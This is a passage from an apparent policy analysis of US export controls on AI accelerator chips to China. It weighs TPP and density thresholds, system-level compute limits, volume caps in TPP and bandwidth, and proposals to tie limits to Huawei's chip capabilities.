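Designers would still build up to whatever limits remain. The strongest chip that qualifies under the January rule would have about a third more arithmetic speed and bandwidth than the H200. A B30A with a quarter of its arithmetic units switched off would have a TPP of about 20,250 and would also qualify. Halving both a chip's TPP and its silicon area leaves its performance density unchanged, so a density limit would catch a cut-down Blackwell chip. The January test for case-by-case review has no density limit.

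A threshold based on the time a chip needs for a stated job would treat the H20 more realistically. The H20 scored 0.70 H100s on the mixed job used earlier and 0.15 on arithmetic alone, so a limit of half an H100 would cover it only under the mixed score. A measured score would be hard to administer because software updates could push a chip over the limit after its sale. A score calculated from specifications would avoid this problem. BIS already requires a laboratory to confirm each chip's TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity, which are most of the figures the calculation needs.

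Complexity would be the main drawback. According to the 2023 Federal Register notice, one commenter on the 2022 rule complained that only a small group of specialists could understand it and that cautious companies would restrict legitimate trade. BIS disagreed that the rule was so hard to understand but simplified the calculation. A published calculator and a list of scores for common chips would help smaller exporters.

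**System-level limits** restrict the concentration of computing power, which matters most for training. The November limit of 12 million TPP corresponds to about 760 H100s or 220 B300s. At an MFU of 40%, a site of that size would need more than a year to complete a 16-bit training run of 10²⁵ operations. The limit is therefore strict for training, but 760 H100s could still serve a popular model to many users.

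Operators can spread chips over more sites to stay under the limit, but the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network. Replacing the roughly 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad would take about 1,350 unlinked sites just below the limit, which seems impractical. Checking who uses the chips is a more serious problem, since customers can hide their ownership and a data centre can change its customers after the sale. The rule also appears not to cover a foreign data centre full of H20s, because it applies to chips in the controlled categories and the H20 falls below them.

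**Volume caps.** No per-chip limit can stop buyers from using many weak chips to do the work of a few strong ones, but a cap on total volume addresses this directly. A cap set in TPP, however, favours buyers who want chips for inference and choose older ones. The 26.9 million TPP that the 2025 exception allowed would cover H200s with about 8,200 TB/s of total memory bandwidth, but B300s with only about 4,000 TB/s. A second cap in TB/s would fix this with little extra work, because exporters already report bandwidth.

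Another weakness of the January cap is that it applies to each product separately, so China's total allowance grows with every eligible chip that sells well in the United States. A single cap across all products would be tighter. Caps also require a running count of chips, which misses smuggled ones. For China alone the paperwork seems manageable, since BIS expected the January policy to bring only about 100 more applications a year. Quotas for most of the world, as in the 2025 framework, would burden many buyers who have no connection to China.

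John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' select committee on China, proposed in a letter to the Commerce Department that the threshold should follow what Chinese companies can produce. The SCALE Act sets it at 110% of that level. This would allow sales of chips just good enough to compete with Huawei's without giving China much that it lacks. It would also solve the problem of limits that nobody updates.

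The result would depend heavily on which Chinese chip sets the standard. If exporters could sell chips with up to 110% of the 910C's TPP and bandwidth, the limits would be about 14,000 TPP and 3.5 TB/s, which would exclude the H200 on both measures and the H20 on bandwidth. If Huawei's newer 950DT were the standard, the TPP limit would fall by more than a third, to about 8,800, but the bandwidth limit would rise to about 4.4 TB/s, and the H20 would qualify.

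Officials would also have to decide what counts as Chinese production. IFP reports that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip found dies from Taiwan's TSMC and HBM from South Korea. If those chips count, stockpiled foreign parts would raise the limit on American exports. A 10% margin requires better data than anyone outside Huawei has, because published figures for the 910C's peak performance differ by 13%.
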